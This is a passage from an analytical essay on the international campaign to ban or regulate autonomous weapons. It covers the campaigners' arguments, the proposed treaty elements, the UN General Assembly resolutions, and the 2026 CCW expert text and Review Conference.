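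In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to lead with human dignity rather than security. They criticised campaigners for leading with the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might make that claim obsolete and because the claim implies that machines may kill soldiers freely.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaign with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers. A landmine is a recognisable object that causes recognisable injuries, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so campaigners have no typical wound to photograph and no clear category to ban. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it sounds like science fiction and has helped opponents to call the talks premature. Rosert and Sauer recommended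 asking for a rule that requires human control, which the campaign had already begun to do.

Both articles mention arms races and escalation only briefly. Rosert and Sauer believed that successful campaigns need a simple, concrete and emotional message, and it is hard to make one out of two swarms reacting wrongly to each other over the sea. But the security argument has the durability they wanted, because making a weapon more accurate does not reassure a rival and may give it more reason to catch up. The argument therefore deserves more space when campaigners address defence ministries.

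### Could a treaty slow the race?

The states with the most advanced programmes are the least interested in a ban. At the Geneva talks in November 2026, activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, ABC News reported. Human Rights Watch argues in its 2024 submission that a treaty can influence even states that don't join it, by stigmatising the weapon. The usual precedent is the 1997 landmine treaty, which other states adopted although China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations and the United States tried to weaken the text.

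The comparison is not very reassuring, because an army can give up landmines without losing its next battle in the first few seconds. If autonomous weapons are as decisive as Altmann and Sauer believe, a great power has much more to lose by giving them up, and stigma is unlikely to persuade it. The stronger the case that states will race, the less we can expect from a treaty that the leading powers don't join. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer could still hope that governments were "more or less" in the same position, with no clear division between haves and have-nots, but the American memo makes that harder to believe.

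They also considered a smaller agreement, in which the leading powers would keep their swarms apart and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They rejected it because those powers would not accept the loss of capability and because it would do nothing for the victims of other attacks. The first reason is odd, since those powers would lose even more capability under a full ban. The smaller agreement looks more promising than a full ban for preventing accidental escalation.

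Armed groups do not sign treaties, though Human Rights Watch says that stigma has sometimes influenced them too. The more practical reply is that these groups could buy or steal advanced systems they could never develop, and would have fewer chances to do so if there were fewer producers. Manufacturers can also help without a treaty. In 2022 the coalition welcomed a pledge by six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, to prevent the weaponisation of their general-purpose robots. Neither a treaty nor such pledges would stop a group from fitting free software to a commercial drone.

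Verification is a harder problem. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remote-controlled one, and the difference may be a checkbox on the operator's screen. Inspectors can count missiles, but no state would let them read its weapons' software, and an army could change the setting back minutes after they left. Altmann and Sauer therefore proposed checks after an attack. A "glass box" in each weapon would log what the sensors detected and what the operator ordered. The state would keep this record, and the box would store a cryptographic code calculated from it. If anyone altered the record, the code would no longer match. A state accused of an illegal attack would have to give the record to an international body.

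The log might establish whether a person ordered a particular strike. It would do much less to prevent an arms race, because rivals worry about what a weapon could do after a software change, and the log covers only what the weapon has done. Logging would also require a state at war to fit the recording boxes honestly and hand over its records.

Some autonomous weapons may also make war less likely. If a ship can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, an enemy gains less from a surprise attack and the ship's captain has less reason to strike first. Altmann and Sauer mostly leave such systems out of their criticism, since they do a fixed task in a controlled setting and fire at objects. But they warn that some also shoot automatically at the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and attack. Defences can also alarm a rival. An American idea for using stealthy drones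 against missiles reportedly disturbed Russia, and during the Cold War both superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences. A 2013 proposal by Altmann and Mark Gubrud discussed possible exceptions for existing anti-missile systems. Such an exception could cover the Phalanx guns on a warship, but it would need careful wording to exclude a gun that fires back at people.

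## The treaty they propose and the forum they want

The treaty the campaigners now propose would let a warship keep its Phalanx guns but forbid a sentry gun that selects people as targets. *Losing Humanity* had called for a simpler ban on all fully autonomous weapons. In November 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which instead proposed a general duty to keep human control over force, bans on the most objectionable weapons and rules for the rest. Human Rights Watch set out the same structure in *A Hazard to Human Rights* in 2025.

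### What the treaty would contain

The treaty would cover all autonomous weapons systems, in war and in peacetime policing, though many would remain legal. Docherty wants this broad scope so that states have to assess all of them and no dangerous type is left out. Negotiators would also avoid arguing over what counts as "fully" autonomous, which had been a problem in the 2012 report.

The treaty would give states a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the "use of force". The laws of war mostly regulate "attacks", meaning violence against an enemy in an armed conflict, so a duty to control attacks would not apply to police at a demonstration. "Use of force", which is also the term in the UN standards for police, covers both war and policing. Because the duty concerns what people do rather than a kind of machine, Docherty hopes it will apply to technology that nobody has foreseen.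 It might also cover software that recommends targets to soldiers, if they approve its recommendations too quickly to judge them.

The treaty would ban states from developing, producing or using two kinds of weapons. The first is weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. This would probably include a drone that kept learning after launch, so that its operator could not predict what it would attack. The second is autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would protect enemy soldiers as well as civilians. It would apply however accurate the sensors were, so campaigners would no longer need to prove that machines can't tell fighters from civilians.

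The treaty would also regulate the autonomous weapons it did not ban. Operators would have to understand how a weapon works and be able to intervene. The weapon would have to be predictable and reliable, with limits on its targets and on where and for how long it could operate. An air force might still use a Harpy, for example, but only briefly and over an area where it knew that all the radars were military.

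This structure answers much of Schmitt's reply to *Losing Humanity*. The attack he describes on tanks in a remote desert would be lawful if the operator limited the weapon to a suitable area and time. But allowing such attacks is hard to reconcile with the argument from dignity, because a tank has a crew, and a missile that recognises the tank's heat shape can no more value their lives than a sentry gun can. There is a stronger practical case for treating weapons that target vehicles differently from those that target people. Civilians rarely drive tanks, and armed forces have long relied on weapons that home in on vehicles and ships, so few would accept a ban on them. The ICRC made a similar distinction in May 2021, when it recommended bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

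"Meaningful human control" also needs more detail than Docherty gives it. She lists its components but doesn't set the thresholds needed to settle hard cases such as the Phalanx operator's half-second.

The proposal does less to address the security worries. Docherty's outline bans development, production and use but does not mention transfers, which the landmine treaty bans. It also omits verification and armed groups. The outline covers only the main obligations, so a full draft could add all three.

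Even under the treaty, a state could sell a permitted anti-radar drone to a buyer who changed its target profile. Two swarms that attacked only each other's drones would be targeting objects, so the ban on targeting people would not stop them from starting a war by accident. A strict rule on human intervention might prevent this, but only by removing the swarms' speed advantage. The treaty is much better suited to keeping armed robots away from protesters than to slowing an arms race.

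### Why the campaigners want a vote

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued for a different forum in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (December 2021) and *An Agenda for Action* (November 2022). They objected to the CCW's consensus rule, which gives each member a veto, and to its focus on IHL, which left little room to discuss policing.

*Crunch Time* came out just before a CCW review conference that failed to agree on negotiations. *An Agenda for Action* then compared two alternatives to the CCW: negotiations under the General Assembly and a separate process run by willing states. In 2025 Human Rights Watch asked for a forum where states share a purpose, decide by vote, work to deadlines and include civil society.

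The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are the precedents for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban, and 122 of them did. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, were banned in a similar way. After CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

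The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states can use the General Assembly to bypass a veto. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a UN conference in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was also negotiated under the General Assembly, but it is a less encouraging example because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

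The older precedents have weakened too. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and later that year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia and fear an invasion. If governments in that position want landmines back, they are unlikely to give up autonomous drones for a norm that Russia rejects.

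### The votes in New York

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported that Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on the subject on 1 November. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India were among the four opponents.

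A year later the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It went further than the first resolution by arranging talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six countries attended the talks in May 2025. They could discuss human rights and security as well as IHL, but the meeting was informal and had no power to negotiate.

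The UN General Assembly passed the next resolution, 80/57, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and noted the secretary-general's calls for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. Member states encouraged "further exchanges" but did not arrange another round in New York. They called on CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". By then the General Assembly was putting pressure on the Geneva talks more than offering an alternative to them.

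Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed. In the General Assembly's First Committee, 161 states voted in favour in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Not all of those 163 votes were endorsements of a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing one. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries that had called for a binding instrument, which is a better measure of support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters halfway through the CCW conference of November 2026. The CCW has only 128 members, some of which oppose a treaty, so the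 count of 129 must include countries outside it. A General Assembly process would include those countries.

### The case against a treaty

Russia told the secretary-general in 2024 that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient and that it saw no convincing reason for new limits. Israel also considers existing law adequate. India has called a binding treaty premature. In December 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

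Opponents of a new treaty argue that the law already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with it. General Assembly resolution 80/57 reaffirms that states must not use weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. The campaigners reply that lawmakers wrote the existing rules for human decision-makers, and that the rules don't specify how much control a person must keep over a machine. The campaigners' argument is stronger, because governments that agree on the general rule can still disagree about whether an operator with half a second to react is in control, and a treaty could settle that.

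Russia and India also object that work in the General Assembly duplicates the CCW's, and Israel adds that the CCW weighs military needs against humanitarian ones. The duplication objection was fair while the CCW's experts were making progress on a text, but the CCW has not covered policing, and many countries do not belong to it. Duplication also cannot explain all the resistance. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two other resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One concerned AI in nuclear command systems, which the CCW does not regulate because it covers conventional weapons.

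The most serious objection is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind mostly countries that were never going to build the weapons. This objection is strong for war, given the campaigners' own warnings about an arms race. It applies less to policing, because a country that bans armed robots from its own streets protects its citizens whether or not Russia or the United States does the same. The campaigners could emphasize this more, since it suggests that a treaty with little effect on the battlefield might still be worth having, at least in countries whose governments obey it.

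### The 2026 text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent three years drafting elements of an instrument. On 1 September 2026, at its last session, Docherty urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. In her statement, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she praised a paragraph on human control and judgement that required a responsible chain of command and limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. The paragraph also allowed only humans to change the targets or the mission, and required a way to deactivate the weapon. These provisions are close to the rules the campaigners want for permitted weapons.

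The draft did not ban weapons that target people or refer explicitly to human rights law. Docherty asked for both changes but said they "can wait for negotiations". In the meantime, she pointed to the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL", which leaves room for human rights law.

She was postponing two of the main things that the campaign had added to its original case. This made tactical sense because any government could have used a new demand as a reason to reject the whole draft. But negotiations in the CCW would also need consensus, so a government that opposed the additions in September could block them again later. The campaigners would lose little if the text later moved to a forum that votes, but they might never get either provision back if the talks stayed in Geneva.

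The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the group reached consensus on a text on 5 September. Løvold, whose organisation Lex International wants a treaty, called the final report heavily watered down. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

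### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the conference never formally adopted its agenda and met informally all week.

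A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Løvold describes how the proposal was then weakened. By Thursday evening the text included alternatives for most of its important words, and some delegations wanted the new instrument mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Late on Friday the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

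Members were left with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. According to ABC News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the result was a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Human Rights Watch called it disappointing.

The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said states would now have to work out which weapons could be banned under international humanitarian law and which should be regulated, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). If states keep to that task, the talks will again exclude policing.

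Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Rauf was more cautious, telling Deen that the treaty's strongest supporters were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, but that a process like the one on cluster munitions would depend on their political will and on what the next two years produced. Canada and Norway had acted soon after CCW members failed to agree on a ban, but this time the members agreed on just enough to give hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028.

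The General Assembly could open negotiations without waiting for the CCW. Roughly 130 countries support a treaty, about two thirds of the UN's membership, which would probably be enough if they all voted for it. But many of them have so far preferred to keep the military powers involved in the talks, and in 2025 they voted to ask the CCW to finish its work.
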